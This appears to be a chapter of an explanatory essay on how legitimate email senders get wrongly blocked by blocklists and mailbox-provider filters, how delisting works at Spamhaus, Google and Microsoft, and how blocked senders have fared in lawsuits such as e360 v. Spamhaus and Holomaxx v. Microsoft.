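When a blocklist operator closes down, mail servers sometimes keep querying the list because nobody has changed their settings. Lewis and Sergeant's guidance for list operators describes some who responded by listing the entire internet, usually to make administrators notice and remove the dead list. Until the administrators removed it, any server that used the list to refuse mail refused everyone's mail.

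Lewis and Sergeant tell operators not to do this and to give plenty of warning before closing. Administrators can also protect themselves. By convention, every working list of addresses includes the test address 127.0.0.2 and leaves out 127.0.0.1. If a server looks up 127.0.0.1 and finds it listed, the list is broken and the server should stop using it.

Li and colleagues collected 946 lists from public websites and ran this check, along with a similar one for lists of domains. Only 126 were active and followed the convention. Many of the other 820 had probably just stopped responding, so failing the check doesn't mean a list was listing the whole internet. An administrator who copies a list's name from an old web page still has a good chance of choosing one that nobody maintains.

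The plumber can do very little about this kind of block. The list returns the same result for every sender, so the plumber has no accusation to answer, and there may be no operator left to write to. Only the administrator of the customer's mail server can fix it. The same would be true of an AI agent whose developer had switched on blocklist checks and then forgotten about them.

### Mistakes at the mailbox providers

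A sender can lose mail without being on any blocklist, because mailbox providers keep changing their own filters and some of the changes go wrong. On 5 February 2026, Microsoft's email service for organisations began quarantining legitimate messages as phishing. In a customer alert, *EX1227432* (2026), Microsoft attributed the problem to an updated rule about links that was meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. It later traced the fault to a logic error in the rule, which had flagged thousands of legitimate links.

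The Exchange Online fault lasted until 12 February. Microsoft released the quarantined messages, which is a better remedy than most blocked senders get, but some arrived up to a week late. While engineers were still working through the quarantine, Expert Insights' *Microsoft Investigates Exchange Online Issue Causing False Phishing Alerts* reported that Microsoft had not disclosed how many customers the fault affected. The alert went to organisations that use the service, so an outside sender, such as a plumber, would have had no reason to see it.

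This was far from the first such incident. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* lists several from the year before:

- Early in 2025, Microsoft's anti-spam systems quarantined legitimate messages.
- In May 2025, a machine learning model marked mail from Gmail as spam.
- In September 2025, a fault stopped users from opening links in emails and in Teams, Microsoft's chat service.

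The September fault affected web addresses that contained another web address. Cyber Security News reported that Microsoft confirmed the links were safe, and that the filter had also quarantined some emails unnecessarily.

In the February and September cases, the filter flagged a link rather than the sender's record, so a sender who checked every public blocklist would have found nothing wrong. The plumber might have discovered the problem only by noticing that several customers had stopped replying in the same week.

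Gmail's spam checks began to fail on 24 January 2026, and the failures lasted 4 hours and 53 minutes. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), a brief fault in one component set off a flood of retries that overloaded the checking systems. Gmail delivered messages anyway, with a banner warning that it had not scanned them. Some arrived up to ten minutes late, and many lacked the usual labels for promotions and social updates. Google says that no mail was lost.

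When Gmail couldn't check a message, it delivered the message and told the user, so its failure, unlike Microsoft's, didn't wrongly block senders. This exposes people to some risk for a few hours, but they can still read legitimate mail, such as a plumber's quote. Google's monitoring also detected the problem within ten minutes, because an overloaded system produces obvious errors. A bad rule is harder to notice, because the filter just appears to be catching more phishing than usual.

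Providers also block mail on purpose when the sender hasn't met a technical requirement. Capstone Technologies Group's *Microsoft Email Security Blocks Legitimate Business Mail Unexpectedly* reports that Outlook and Hotmail have been rejecting legitimate business email, mostly from domains without DMARC. DMARC is a public record in which a domain's owner states how other servers should handle mail that claims to come from the domain but fails checks on its origin. The report comes from a single IT company, so it's unclear how widespread the problem is.

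Demanding records such as DMARC is reasonable, because forging mail from a domain is easier without them. But a small business may never have heard of DMARC, and a customer who has asked it for a quote wouldn't want to lose the quote over a missing record, so the block is wrongful by the customer's rules. The sender does at least get an error code and can add the record.

Domain reputation is worse in this respect, because there may be no public entry to look up. IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* describes OutVoice, a four-person company whose emails were landing in spam folders, some with a phishing warning. Nobody at the company knew where to get help. Diao, the person the others asked, knew only to fill in a Google form, and compared it to "screaming into the void." This is the company's account, and Google may have had grounds for its verdict, but if it did,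 OutVoice had no way to find out what they were.

### How often does it happen?

Mail from established senders mostly gets through. Postmastery's *PoMa Benchmark Q4* (2025) reports delivery rates for late 2024 of 99.39% at Gmail and 99.78% at Outlook, which leaves about one message in 160 undelivered at Gmail and one in 450 at Outlook. Failed checks on the sender's identity were a major cause at Gmail, while the reputation of the sender's address and listings by Spamhaus were common causes at Outlook.

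These rates don't measure how often providers filter mail by mistake. Some of the undelivered messages were surely spam, or went to addresses that didn't exist. The rates can also miss mistakes, because a delivery rate normally counts every message that the provider's server accepts, even one that then goes to the junk folder. Most of OutVoice's mail would therefore have counted as delivered. Postmastery also works with businesses that take some trouble over their email, and a plumber with an old server might do much worse.

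Complaints from senders are no better as a measure. IBM's article cites a 2024 survey in which 48% of senders said they struggled to stay out of spam folders, but senders are poor judges of whether people want their mail. It also cites a report that the number of emails flagged as spam nearly doubled during 2024. That could mean filters were making more mistakes, or just that people were sending more spam.

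Blocks based on the reputation of the sender's internet address are the largest group and the hardest to check. RWTH Aachen's *Incoming Mail Summary* (2024) shows that the German university's filters stopped 13.6 million messages on this basis in October 2024, or 64.9% of all incoming mail. The filters identified only 3.4% of incoming mail as spam at a later stage. If one in 10,000 of the reputation blocks was wrong, the university turned away more than 1,300 legitimate messages that month. The true figure could be far lower or far higher, and the summary gives no way to tell.

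The 190 million rejection notices have the same limitation. They show that a server refused a message and often which list it used, but not whether the recipient would have wanted the message. They also leave out messages that servers discarded without sending a notice.

Measuring the rate of wrongful blocks would require taking a random sample of blocked messages and asking the intended recipients about them. Only the mailbox provider could do this for quarantined mail, because it still has the messages and knows whose they are. If a server refused a message during the connection, even the provider may have nothing to sample, because the sender still has the only copy.

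## How does a wrongly listed sender get removed?

A wrongly listed sender must find out which list caused their message to be refused and why they are on it, fix anything wrong with their own server, and ask the list operator to remove the entry. Some operators remove it within minutes, while others charge a fee or don't accept requests.

### From the bounce to the request

If the plumber's quote bounces, the rejection notice often shows where to start. *Blocked by Spamhaus*, from the email provider mail.com, includes a sample notice that names Spamhaus and gives a link for requesting removal.

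Sometimes there is no listing to remove. Some bounces link to Spamhaus' *Your email has bounced back from the recipient*, which explains that the recipient's server is at fault. That server sends its blocklist queries through a public resolver, a shared service that looks up internet names for anyone. Spamhaus doesn't accept free queries sent this way and returns an error code, which the server wrongly treats as a listing. Spamhaus advises the sender to phone the recipient if the message is urgent, and otherwise to try again after 24 hours.

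This notice helps because it stops the plumber from hunting for a fault that doesn't exist. But an outsider still has to report the problem, and can't do it by email. The plumber probably has the customer's phone number, but someone applying for a job might not have the employer's.

If the plumber's address or domain is listed, the plumber looks it up in Spamhaus' free reputation checker, which Spamhaus' *Contact Center* calls "the only path to resolution." The checker shows which list the entry is on, which determines the rules for removal.

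| Spamhaus list | What it covers | Who can ask | How removal works |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | Addresses that automated systems have linked to low-reputation email | Whoever is responsible for the address | Often automatic; entries normally expire three days after the last detection |
| Domain Blocklist | Domains with a poor reputation | Anyone who believes the domain qualifies for removal | By form, with no guarantee; entries expire when the domain stops matching the criteria |
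| Policy Blocklist | Addresses that should not send mail directly | The mail server's administrator or the internet provider | About 15 minutes; an administrator's exclusion lasts a year |
| Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | Spam sources and the services that support them | Only the internet provider | Spamhaus decides after the provider's request |

The sender may have to show that they control the listed IP address. For the Policy Blocklist, Spamhaus accepts removal requests only from an email address whose domain matches the mail server, and rejects free accounts such as Gmail. A plumber who runs a mail server can pass this test easily, and it would keep out most strangers. A plumber who rents space on a hosting company's server doesn't control the IP address and has to ask the company to request removal.

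The next step is to address the cause of the listing. Spamhaus' *New Feature* (2025) describes a troubleshooting step added for the CSS list in December 2025. The checker tests whether the name that the mail server gives when it connects to other servers leads to the server's address, and whether that address leads back to the same name. If either test fails, a removal request will probably fail too.

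The checker also shows which names the server has used recently. If the plumber doesn't recognise them, the server may be infected or someone else may be sending mail through the connection. The names are useful evidence, especially since Spamhaus doesn't provide samples of the spam behind CSS listings.

Withholding the samples makes sense because they can reveal which addresses are spam traps. Li and colleagues point out that two other operators, Surriel and Manitu, let listed senders see the emails that led to the listing. An attacker can send a differently marked email to each of many addresses, then identify the traps from the emails the operator shows. A server name reveals less than a whole email, although an attacker might be able to vary that too.

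The plumber then explains what they have fixed and submits the request. The checker either removes the entry automatically or opens a ticket with Spamhaus staff. Senders who keep getting relisted lose automatic removal, so that staff can discuss the problem with them first (Miller, 2022, *View, request and manage IP & Domain removals from the Customer Portal*).

Once Spamhaus approves a removal from its Domain Blocklist, the removal should take only a few minutes, but Spamhaus warns that some servers may use old data for up to 24 hours. The plumber also has to send the quote again, because delisting doesn't deliver mail that a server has already refused.

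Getting off the SBL is much harder for the plumber. Spamhaus requires the sender to fix the problem, describe the fix to the internet provider's abuse team and persuade the team to request removal. Spamhaus alone then decides whether to remove the entry. Miller explains that until it does, the sender can't request removal of the same address from Spamhaus' other lists.

Going through the provider makes some sense because it can disconnect a spammer and confirm that the problem is over, while a spammer's own assurances deserve little trust. But if the plumber is listed because of another customer's spam, the provider may have tolerated that spam. The plumber then depends on the provider to admit and fix the problem, and moving to another host may be quicker.

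### The standards for list operators

Lewis and Sergeant's guidance of 2012, known as RFC 6471, sets out how a well-run public blocklist should treat the people on it. It represents the consensus of the Anti-Spam Research Group, part of the Internet Research Task Force, and distinguishes between what an operator "must" do and what it merely "should" do. The main standards are:

- The operator should publish its criteria for listing and delisting, and must follow them. It has to explain the purpose of its methods but can keep the details secret.
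- It should keep an audit trail for every listing, preferably in public. It can leave out anything that would expose a spam trap.
- It must disclose how broad and aggressive its listings are, including whether they cover an abuser's neighbours.
- Listings should expire unless the reason for them continues. Automated lists that detect abuse quickly can use very short periods, and someone should periodically review entries made by hand.
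- Senders should have a private way to request removal, and the operator must not use its own list to block their requests.
- The operator should reply within two days and must reply within seven, unless it has already told the sender that further discussion won't lead to removal. If the sender meets the conditions, removal should be just as prompt.
- It must not charge for delisting or for faster handling, or require a donation.
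- After a malfunction, it should be prepared to remove all the doubtful entries at once and explain what happened on its website.

The guidance also advises operators not to add new conditions once a sender has met the published ones. If removal isn't automatic, the list should have several administrators, so that a sender doesn't have to wait for one person to return from holiday.

These rules are sensible, and the ban on fees seems especially important. Lewis and Sergeant compare paid delisting to extortion and a protection racket, and warn that charging for removal damages the reputation of blocklists even when the accusation of extortion is unfair. An operator that charges for removal also earns money from its false listings, which gives it less reason to prevent them.

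The rules on transparency protect senders less than they appear to. Some operators have listed people for insulting them, and Lewis and Sergeant see nothing inherently wrong with these "spite listings" as long as the published criteria include them. Under such criteria, a sender could prove that they have never sent spam and still have no grounds for removal.

The guidance doesn't call for operators to notify the senders they list, so a plumber, for example, may first learn of the listing when an emailed quote bounces. It also doesn't provide for an independent reviewer, so the operator who listed the sender hears the objection and can end the discussion.

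Nobody enforces the guidelines in RFC 6471. Despite its "musts", it is informational rather than an official internet standard, and it applies only to public lists. It leaves responsibility for blocks with the administrators who use a list, so it says they should check things such as whether the list's removal pages work, and recommends that they avoid lists that charge for delisting.

The plumber can also ask the administrator of the customer's server to make an exception, which doesn't require the list operator's agreement and may be the fastest remedy for a single urgent quote. The exception doesn't help with other customers' servers. Administrators' choices of which lists to use are probably also a weak check on bad operators, since an administrator sees the spam a list stops but rarely hears about the quotes it blocks.

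### Removal with no questions asked

Lewis and Sergeant recommend that many lists remove an entry as soon as someone asks, without requiring an explanation. This corrects mistaken listings immediately. If a spammer made the request, a list with fast detection will relist the address after the next batch of spam. A few undeserved removals have little effect on how much spam the list stops, and the policy avoids many arguments that could become serious disputes.

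Operators can limit abuse of the removal process by capping how many requests someone can make, retesting the server, or making repeat offenders wait longer. Spamhaus, for example, offers fast removals from its CSS list with no questions asked, "within limits", and relists an address immediately if it detects the problem again.

The policy also saves a lot of work. Spamhaus says the CSS list normally has between 2 and 4 million entries and gains 300,000 to 400,000 a day. If one new entry in 1,000 led to a request that took a person ten minutes to review, Spamhaus would need 50 to 67 hours of work every day for this list alone. That workload would probably slow down answers for everyone, including innocent senders.

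How well the policy works depends on how quickly the list detects new abuse. When Li and colleagues got their own servers listed, Spamhaus took three minutes to list an address but six hours to list a domain. A spammer could send a lot of mail in six hours, so it's reasonable for Spamhaus to be more careful about removing domains.

The policy doesn't help much when the false evidence recurs. If other customers on the plumber's shared server keep mistyping addresses and hitting spam traps, each removal lasts only until the next mistake. After enough relistings, the server loses automatic removal, just as a spammer's would. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause this by getting a victim listed about once a week. An operator therefore needs to count how often it relists a sender, but should also check whether the same doubtful kind of evidence caused each listing.

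### What operators do in practice

Li and colleagues also reviewed the websites and public reports of 29 blocklist providers. Most remove entries automatically after a time and let senders ask for earlier removal. Many of them therefore follow at least this part of the guidance, but six make early removal difficult:

- Gbudb doesn't accept removal requests.
- Justspam requires the sender to be absent from 14 other popular lists first.
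- S5h accepts requests only from the listed address itself, which shuts out customers of a hosting company because they don't control the shared server.
- UCEPROTECT, Spfbl and Backscatterer charge for early removal, with fees of up to $500.

Justspam's rule seems particularly unfair to a wrongly listed sender, because one operator's mistake can keep another operator's mistake in place.

The three fees break the rule against charging, but relatively few servers rely on these lists. In the rejection notices that Li and colleagues studied, at most about 1.2% of the domains that used blocklists used one of the three. If the plumber is on no other blocklist, waiting or phoning the affected customer probably makes more sense than paying $500.

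Spamhaus charges nothing for removal and warns senders that anyone who offers it for a fee is running a scam. Its commercial partner, Spamhaus Technology, sells access to the data, but Spamhaus says that only the non-commercial Spamhaus Project controls the listings. According to Miller, paying customers do get some conveniences, as they don't have to confirm their email address for each request and can track all their requests in one place.

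Spamhaus lets only certain people request removal from the SBL. Lewis and Sergeant advise most lists against limiting requests to particular people, such as network operators, because checking who they are takes too much effort. The SBL's focus on known spammers and their suppliers may justify the exception, but the restriction also applies to an innocent sender who shares an address with a spammer.

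Secrecy about the criteria is harder to judge. Spamhaus explains in general terms how its Domain Blocklist works but won't reveal most of the specific criteria. This is compatible with RFC 6471, which protects an operator's methods, but the secrecy gives the plumber little to argue against.

Removal is harder for new businesses. Spamhaus treats an unknown domain's reputation as "poor" by default, and removes a listing once the domain has built a good record through legitimate mail. A domain has to match several criteria to get listed, so being new shouldn't be enough. But once a domain is listed, having its mail refused makes it harder to build that record.

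#### How long listings last

Senders who don't ask for removal have to wait for the listing to expire. In Li and colleagues' test, SpamCop removed the researchers' address within about three days of their last email. Most other blocklists took 7 to 14 days, and Brukalai took 30. The S5h listing didn't expire, so the researchers had to request removal.

Spamhaus took seven days in this test, longer than the three it now gives for CSS entries. The address may also have been on another of its lists, or Spamhaus may have changed its rules since.

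Some smaller lists keep entries much longer. Under NordSpam's policy (2018), entries don't expire automatically, though NordSpam may recheck old ones at random. Tornevall's *DNS Procedures for removals* sets a 365-day listing period for spam, which is far too long for a home connection whose address changes every few days.

A correction can also expire. A sender who gets an address excluded from Spamhaus' Policy Blocklist has to renew the exclusion after a year, or sooner if the internet provider has chosen a shorter period. In *Spamhaus PBL on static IP* (2021), a customer of the British provider Plusnet complains that a mail server with a fixed address goes back on the list about every six months. The error message suggested that Plusnet had marked the whole address range as dynamic. In *Static IPs and PBL* (2024), another Plusnet customer had just removed a fixed address from the list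 for the second time.

The operator has good reason to recheck an exclusion, because someone else may have taken over the address. But it could send a reminder before the exclusion lapses, or test whether the same mail server is still there. Otherwise, a sender who has already shown that the listing is wrong learns that the exclusion has lapsed only when another message bounces. In the Plusnet case, the provider could also fix the cause by correcting its own records.

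#### What senders report

Even experts can find a listing hard to understand. In August 2025 the CSS list included the mailing list server of the North American Network Operators' Group, whose members run large parts of the internet. In the discussion on NANOG (2025), Bryan Fields wrote that the cause was unclear and that Spamhaus didn't "give much info". Michael Rathbun, who helps legitimate senders get their mail delivered, replied that his clients occasionally got listed too, but Spamhaus was normally quite responsive.

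One sender describes the manual process in *Spamhaus issue returned again!*, a post on a forum run by the software company Zoho. The checker had flagged the address for "manual removal only", and the sender emailed Spamhaus but received only an automated reply. The post doesn't show whether the listing was wrong, and people are more likely to post about a removal that failed than one that worked.

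Li and colleagues measured how long entries lasted, but not how quickly operators answered removal requests, so their results don't show how many operators meet the two-day or seven-day standard. That evidence would have to come from the operators or from an experiment in which researchers get their own test servers listed, request removal from each operator, and time the replies. To find out how often operators reject requests from innocent senders, the researchers would also need some cases that look suspicious, because a clean test server is easier to clear than a shared one with a long history.

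For now, automatic removal on request seems the most useful feature for a sender with a one-off false listing, since it can work on the same day. Short expiry needs no paperwork and helps senders who don't know they are listed. But a seven-day expiry is too slow for the plumber, whose customer may hire someone else within two days, and a promise to reply within two days may also be too slow.

### Disputes over reputation at Google and Microsoft

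A sender with a bad reputation at a mailbox provider has no public entry to remove, but the provider can still give reasons for some blocks. Gmail, for example, returns an error code and an explanation when it refuses a message that breaks its technical rules. Code 5.7.27 means the message failed a check against SPF, a public record of which servers may send mail for a domain. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists these codes with links to instructions.

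Google began rejecting more non-compliant mail in November 2025. Rejection is harsher than sending mail to the spam folder, but a rejected sender at least learns what to fix.

Google also offers Postmaster Tools, a set of dashboards that show domain owners whether their mail meets the requirements and how often Gmail users report it as spam. The old version also rates the reputation of the domain and address, but the new one does not. Google plans to retire the old version, although it has postponed the date. Google's *Learn about the deprecation of the old Postmaster Tools interface* explains that the ratings are hard for most senders to act on, change slowly, and can mislead because reputation is only one factor in delivery.

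Those are fair criticisms of the ratings as a guide to fixing problems. But a poor rating also shows a sender that Google has judged them unfavourably, and they can't easily challenge that judgment without knowing about it. Keeping the rating and adding the main reasons for it would be better for disputes.

Senders who follow Google's rules but whose messages still land in spam can ask for what Google calls mitigation. According to Google's *Sender Contact Form*, they should have a high rate of messages classified as spam but few spam reports from users. Google reviews requests against "objective criteria and thresholds", which the form doesn't specify. If Google agrees, it temporarily disables the signals that caused the problem and expects the domain to be in good standing by the time the mitigation ends.

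This is a good remedy in principle. Like removal with no questions asked, it gives the sender a chance to show that people want the mail, and the risk to Google is limited because the relief is temporary.

According to its FAQ, Google offers mitigation only to bulk senders who meet all its requirements. A sender is permanently classed as a bulk sender after sending close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Bulk senders become ineligible for mitigation if users report more than 0.3% of their mail as spam, and must stay below that rate for seven days in a row to qualify again.

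The threshold could be difficult to meet for a business that once sent a large Christmas mailing and now sends 100 messages a day. It still counts as a bulk sender, and a single complaint would put its complaint rate for the day at 1%. If Google applies the rule literally, one complaint a week could keep the business from ever qualifying.

The plumber, who sends perhaps 20 emails a day, has the opposite problem. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* says that Postmaster Tools may have no data for low-volume senders, to protect users' privacy, and that these senders may need to send more email before Google can analyse a request made through the form. It wouldn't be sensible for the plumber to send thousands of unwanted emails to get help with one quote, and Google also advises senders not to increase their volume too quickly.

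A small sender could instead ask the customer to look in the spam folder and mark the quote as legitimate. This would probably give Google more information about that message than a form would, but the customer first has to learn that the quote exists.

OutVoice's complaint about Google's form fits this pattern, but one company's account isn't enough to show how Google usually treats small senders. The published rules don't show how many requests Google grants or how long it takes.

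Microsoft 365's process for removing blocked addresses appears simpler. Hostek's *Delisting and IP Lookups from Common Blacklist*, a guide from a web hosting company, says the sender looks up the address, confirms the request by email, and follows a link to delist it. Hostek adds that the address may already have come off the list automatically. A plumber with an ordinary mail server could do this without first sending thousands of messages.

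Delisting an address doesn't help if the provider blocked the message for another reason, such as Microsoft's faulty link rule in February 2026. Senders caught by that rule needed a way to report the wrongly blocked message and its link to someone who could notice that many others had the same complaint.

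## What happened when blocked senders went to courts and regulators?

When a removal request fails, a sender can sue the list operator or the mailbox provider. Few senders who sued have won, and no court in the main email cases held a trial on whether the sender deserved the block. Some defendants settled, Spamhaus twice let a US court rule against it by default, and other courts held that the sender had no claim even if everything it alleged was true.

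### Lists used for pressure

The Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS) ran the first blocklist, the Realtime Blackhole List. MAPS was so sure of its right to publish the list that its website had a page called "How to Sue Us", and several companies sued it in 2000.

In June 2000, MAPS listed Media3, a web hosting company in Massachusetts, as "spam-friendly", chiefly because it hosted websites that sold tools to spammers. Media3 asked a federal court to order its removal from the list, and the court refused in January 2001. According to InternetNews' *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case* (2001), one reason was that Media3 had not shown that the listing would do it irreparable injury. The court also doubted that "spam-friendly" was defamatory, because the description "appears to be accurate", as quoted in Declan McCullagh's *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List* (2001).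 The two sides settled that August on confidential terms, and MAPS removed Media3's servers from the list.

The listing also affected Media3's other customers. Peacefire, a group that campaigns against internet filtering, had its website on the same network. Two large internet providers, Above.net and Teleglobe, used the MAPS list to block websites as well as email, and smaller providers that bought their connections from them also lost access to those sites. Peacefire's webmaster, Bennett Haselton, told The Register (2001) that people could block sites for themselves if they wanted, but that hardly anyone downstream of these providers realised the blocking was happening.

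The court's reasoning did not help Peacefire. A defamation claim is poorly suited to challenging a collateral listing, because the operator may not have said anything false about the innocent neighbour.

The polling company Harris Interactive did better by suing AOL and Microsoft's Hotmail, which both used the MAPS blocklist, as well as MAPS itself. AOL and Hotmail agreed to let Harris's mail through while it was still on the list. MAPS removed Harris in August 2001, after Harris promised to send mail only to people who had confirmed that they wanted it.

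Spamhaus later used a listing to put pressure on an organisation that wasn't sending spam. In June 2007 it asked nic.at, the registry for Austria's .at domains, to suspend domains that criminals were using to steal bank passwords. The registry refused. It argued that suspending them would break Austrian law, and asked for proof that the owners had registered under false identities. Spamhaus then put the registry's mail server on the Spamhaus Blocklist for several days, under a policy against knowingly supporting spammers for profit, and this disrupted nic.at's mail.

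Spamhaus had a good cause, since people were losing money while the domains stayed up. But nic.at had raised a legal objection, and Spamhaus was both a party to the dispute and the one deciding whether to list nic.at. No court heard the dispute. The domains' technical providers eventually removed or suspended them, so it isn't clear how much the listing achieved.

### How e360's $11.7 million became $3

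The best-known case against a list operator began in 2006. David Linhardt ran e360 Insight, a company near Chicago that sent marketing email for other businesses. Spamhaus had put him and the company on its Register of Known Spam Operations (ROKSO), a list of spammers that at least three internet providers had removed from their networks. Linhardt said that no provider had ever removed e360, and that he had told Spamhaus about the mistake without result. He sued for defamation and for interference with e360's existing contracts and future business.

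Spamhaus first filed an answer that denied many of the claims and raised fourteen defences, including that an Illinois court had no power over a British organisation. A month later, its lawyer told the judge, Charles Kocoras, that Spamhaus wanted to withdraw the answer and take no further part in the case. Kocoras warned that Spamhaus would certainly lose if it did.

When a defendant doesn't defend a case, a US court can enter a default judgment, which treats the facts in the complaint as true. Judge Kocoras awarded $11,715,000, the full amount Linhardt had claimed in a sworn statement. Because the judgment was entered by default, no court examined whether e360 was a spammer.

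Spamhaus refused to recognise the judgment, so e360 asked Judge Kocoras to have Spamhaus's domain name suspended. He declined because this would also cut off all of Spamhaus's lawful online activity, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Judge Won't Suspend Antispam Group Name* (2006).

Spamhaus then changed its mind and appealed. In *E360 Insight v. the Spamhaus Project* (2007), Judge Ripple held that Spamhaus had knowingly given up its defences, so it remained liable. But he threw out the damages because Linhardt's statement gave almost no evidence for the figure. He also threw out the injunction, the court order that restricted future listings.

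The court's reasoning about the injunction would make a good rule for any appeal system. The default judgment established that e360 was not a spammer when Spamhaus listed it, so Spamhaus couldn't list it again on the same evidence. But Spamhaus could list it on new evidence, because the judgment didn't give e360 "a free pass for all time". Judge Ripple also objected that the injunction replaced Spamhaus' criteria with a different test, whether e360 had broken US law.

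Now e360 only had to prove its losses. It missed deadlines, Linhardt repeatedly failed to appear for questioning, and the claim rose to $135 million, fell to $122 million and ended at $30 million. Kocoras (2010), in *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, found that the company had made less than $332,000 in total profit over its five years.

Linhardt had multiplied the number of blocked messages by the revenue he expected from each, and both numbers were unreliable. For 2004 he assumed $29.85 in revenue per thousand messages, but the company's accounts supported $5.09 at most. He counted all of e360's mail to a domain for the year as blocked if the domain sent back one error that mentioned Spamhaus. But people at 19 of the 100 domains he listed as Spamhaus users in 2006 received and clicked on e360's messages that year.

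Kocoras accepted only that e360 had lost three customers, who together paid about $27,000 a month and would probably have stayed for one more month. He awarded e360 that sum, plus a dollar for each of its other two claims. Judge Hamilton's 2011 opinion in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* reduced the award to a dollar for each of the three claims, because the $27,000 was revenue and e360 had never shown how much of it would have been profit.

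Spamhaus (2011) called this a victory, which is fair in financial terms. But neither the result nor e360's conduct in court shows that the listing was right.

Even a more careful sender would have trouble proving its losses. Hamilton pointed out that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email" and gave its list away without recording who used it, so its staff were unlikely to know how many messages the list had stopped. Any records of that are scattered across the servers that did the blocking. The plumber could prove the loss of one quote from a single bounce, but a business that suspects it has lost hundreds of customers may have to estimate, as Linhardt did, and a judge would have to find its estimate more believable than his.

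### An order to give reasons

DatabaseUSA, a marketing data company in Nebraska, was on Spamhaus' Domain Blocklist in May 2017. Spamhaus removed it that November but later listed it again. The company followed the removal procedure, but in June 2019 Spamhaus refused to remove it again, saying that it did not discuss the criteria for the list but that the domain matched several of them. The court's first ruling, issued in May 2020 and reproduced by The Internet Patrol, records this exchange.

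Spamhaus didn't appear in this case either, so DatabaseUSA won by default. The judge, Joseph Bataillon, refused to award anything for a claimed $18 million fall in the value of the business, and the company eventually asked for only one dollar. He also refused a broad injunction that would have required Spamhaus to get the court's permission before listing the company again.

In July 2020 he granted a narrower one. Spamhaus had to publish a statement that the listing had been wrongful. If it ever listed DatabaseUSA again, it had to explain why and say how the company could get off the list. DatabaseUSA welcomed the order and called Spamhaus' practices "arbitrary and unresponsive".

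This is the closest any of these courts came to ordering due process for a blocked sender, because the order required reasons and a way off the blocklist without dictating the result. It's a weak precedent, though, because Spamhaus made no arguments and the judge never had to consider whether an explanation would help spammers avoid detection. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Injunction in Libel Case Against the Spamhaus Project*, a post on a US law blog, argues that past cases don't support forcing a defendant to publish a retraction and explain its future decisions. It also doubts that an English court would enforce the order, because Spamhaus denies any US presence.

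### A libel claim in London

Craig Ames and Robert McGee, two Californians who had built a bulk email business, sued Spamhaus in England, where it couldn't object that the court was foreign. Mr Justice Warby's judgment in *Ames v Spamhaus* (2015) describes a dispute that went wrong well before lawyers became involved.

In December 2013, Spamhaus named McGee and Ames on its website as partners in another man's spam operation. McGee wrote on 31 January 2014 that he and Ames had stopped working with that man in 2011. McGee also answered a follow-up question about two of his companies. Around 8 February, Spamhaus gave McGee and Ames their own entry in ROKSO and put them at the top of its list of the world's ten worst spammers. Spamhaus included the name of McGee's cupcake business among their aliases.

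McGee had not been honest with Spamhaus. He said that they had been out of the email business for three years, but they had worked in it until December 2013. He also wrote that the listing "cannot affect our current businesses", but later claimed serious damage to his reputation.

Spamhaus asked the court to end the case early. It argued that hardly anyone in England had read the pages, putting the number of UK visitors at 176. The claimants' lawyer estimated more than 2,300 views of the main lists. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the claimants had to show that publication had caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputations. Warby held that they had a real prospect of doing so, partly because people in the industry trusted Spamhaus so much that they would probably believe it. Mistakes therefore do more harm when people trust the list operator, which gives the operator more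 reason to check for them.

Warby also considered Spamhaus' published policy that any new information about a listed person, "even remotely connected", reactivated all of that person's old records for six months. He thought this was arguably a "light trigger" that third parties could set off. He also saw some support for the claim that one internet provider had reported the men only because it had seen one of their companies on Spamhaus' own list. If so, the list had produced the evidence that seemed to confirm it. AI agents that share verdicts about senders could easily create the same kind of circular evidence.

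Warby decided only that the claim could go ahead. The men's lawyer pointed out that Spamhaus hadn't produced one example of spam they had sent, while Spamhaus said its evidence was overwhelming. A trial would have tested that evidence, but the men dropped the case and paid Spamhaus' legal costs.

### The US immunity for blocking

US law gives filters a defence that England doesn't. Section 230 of the Communications Act, passed in 1996, is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. Its paragraph (c)(2) protects blocking, in two parts:

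- Part (A) protects a provider or user of an online service who restricts access, in good faith, to material that they consider obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable".
- Part (B) protects whoever gives others the technical means to restrict such material. It doesn't mention good faith.

Spamhaus could have used this argument in Illinois. *Judge Kocoras Cuts Down $11MM Award Against Spamhaus to $27,000*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes it as viable but lost in the procedural mess.

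The leading case on part (B), *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), concerned software rather than email. Kaspersky's security program blocked Zango's software, which showed people advertising, and Zango sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Kaspersky was immune because it supplied a filtering tool. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that such broad immunity could protect a company that blocked its competitors or blocked material out of malice.

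In *Holomaxx v. Microsoft* and a parallel case against Yahoo, a federal judge in California applied the immunity to email. Holomaxx sent bulk marketing email and complained that both providers were filtering it and wouldn't properly explain why. The judge dismissed its claims in 2011, holding that merely alleging bad faith wasn't enough. He found no authority requiring a provider to discuss its reasons in detail or offer the sender a remedy, and thought such a duty would discourage the filtering that Congress wanted to encourage. This is probably the most damaging ruling for blocked senders, because it rejects any duty to give them notice, reasons or a remedy.

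Fisher's worry came up again in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*. The security software maker Malwarebytes began flagging products from its rival Enigma as potentially unwanted programs. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that "otherwise objectionable" does not cover material that a company blocks to hurt a competitor, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2020. When the case returned in 2023, the Ninth Circuit revived Enigma's false advertising claim because labels such as "malicious" and "threat" can be statements of fact that a court can test.

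So the immunity remains broad. A sender may get around it with specific allegations that the filter's owner had an improper motive, but honest mistakes are still protected. The plumber needs roughly the reverse, since most wrongful blocks are probably mistakes and very few come from an improper motive.

#### Could an AI agent's maker or user rely on it?

None of these cases involved an AI agent, but the statute's wording fits one quite well. Part (A) covers users as well as providers, so someone who tells an agent to hide advertising has a good argument for protection if an advertiser sues them, though such a suit is unlikely. The agent's maker could point to part (B). The statute's definition of the software it covers includes tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which nearly describes a morning brief.

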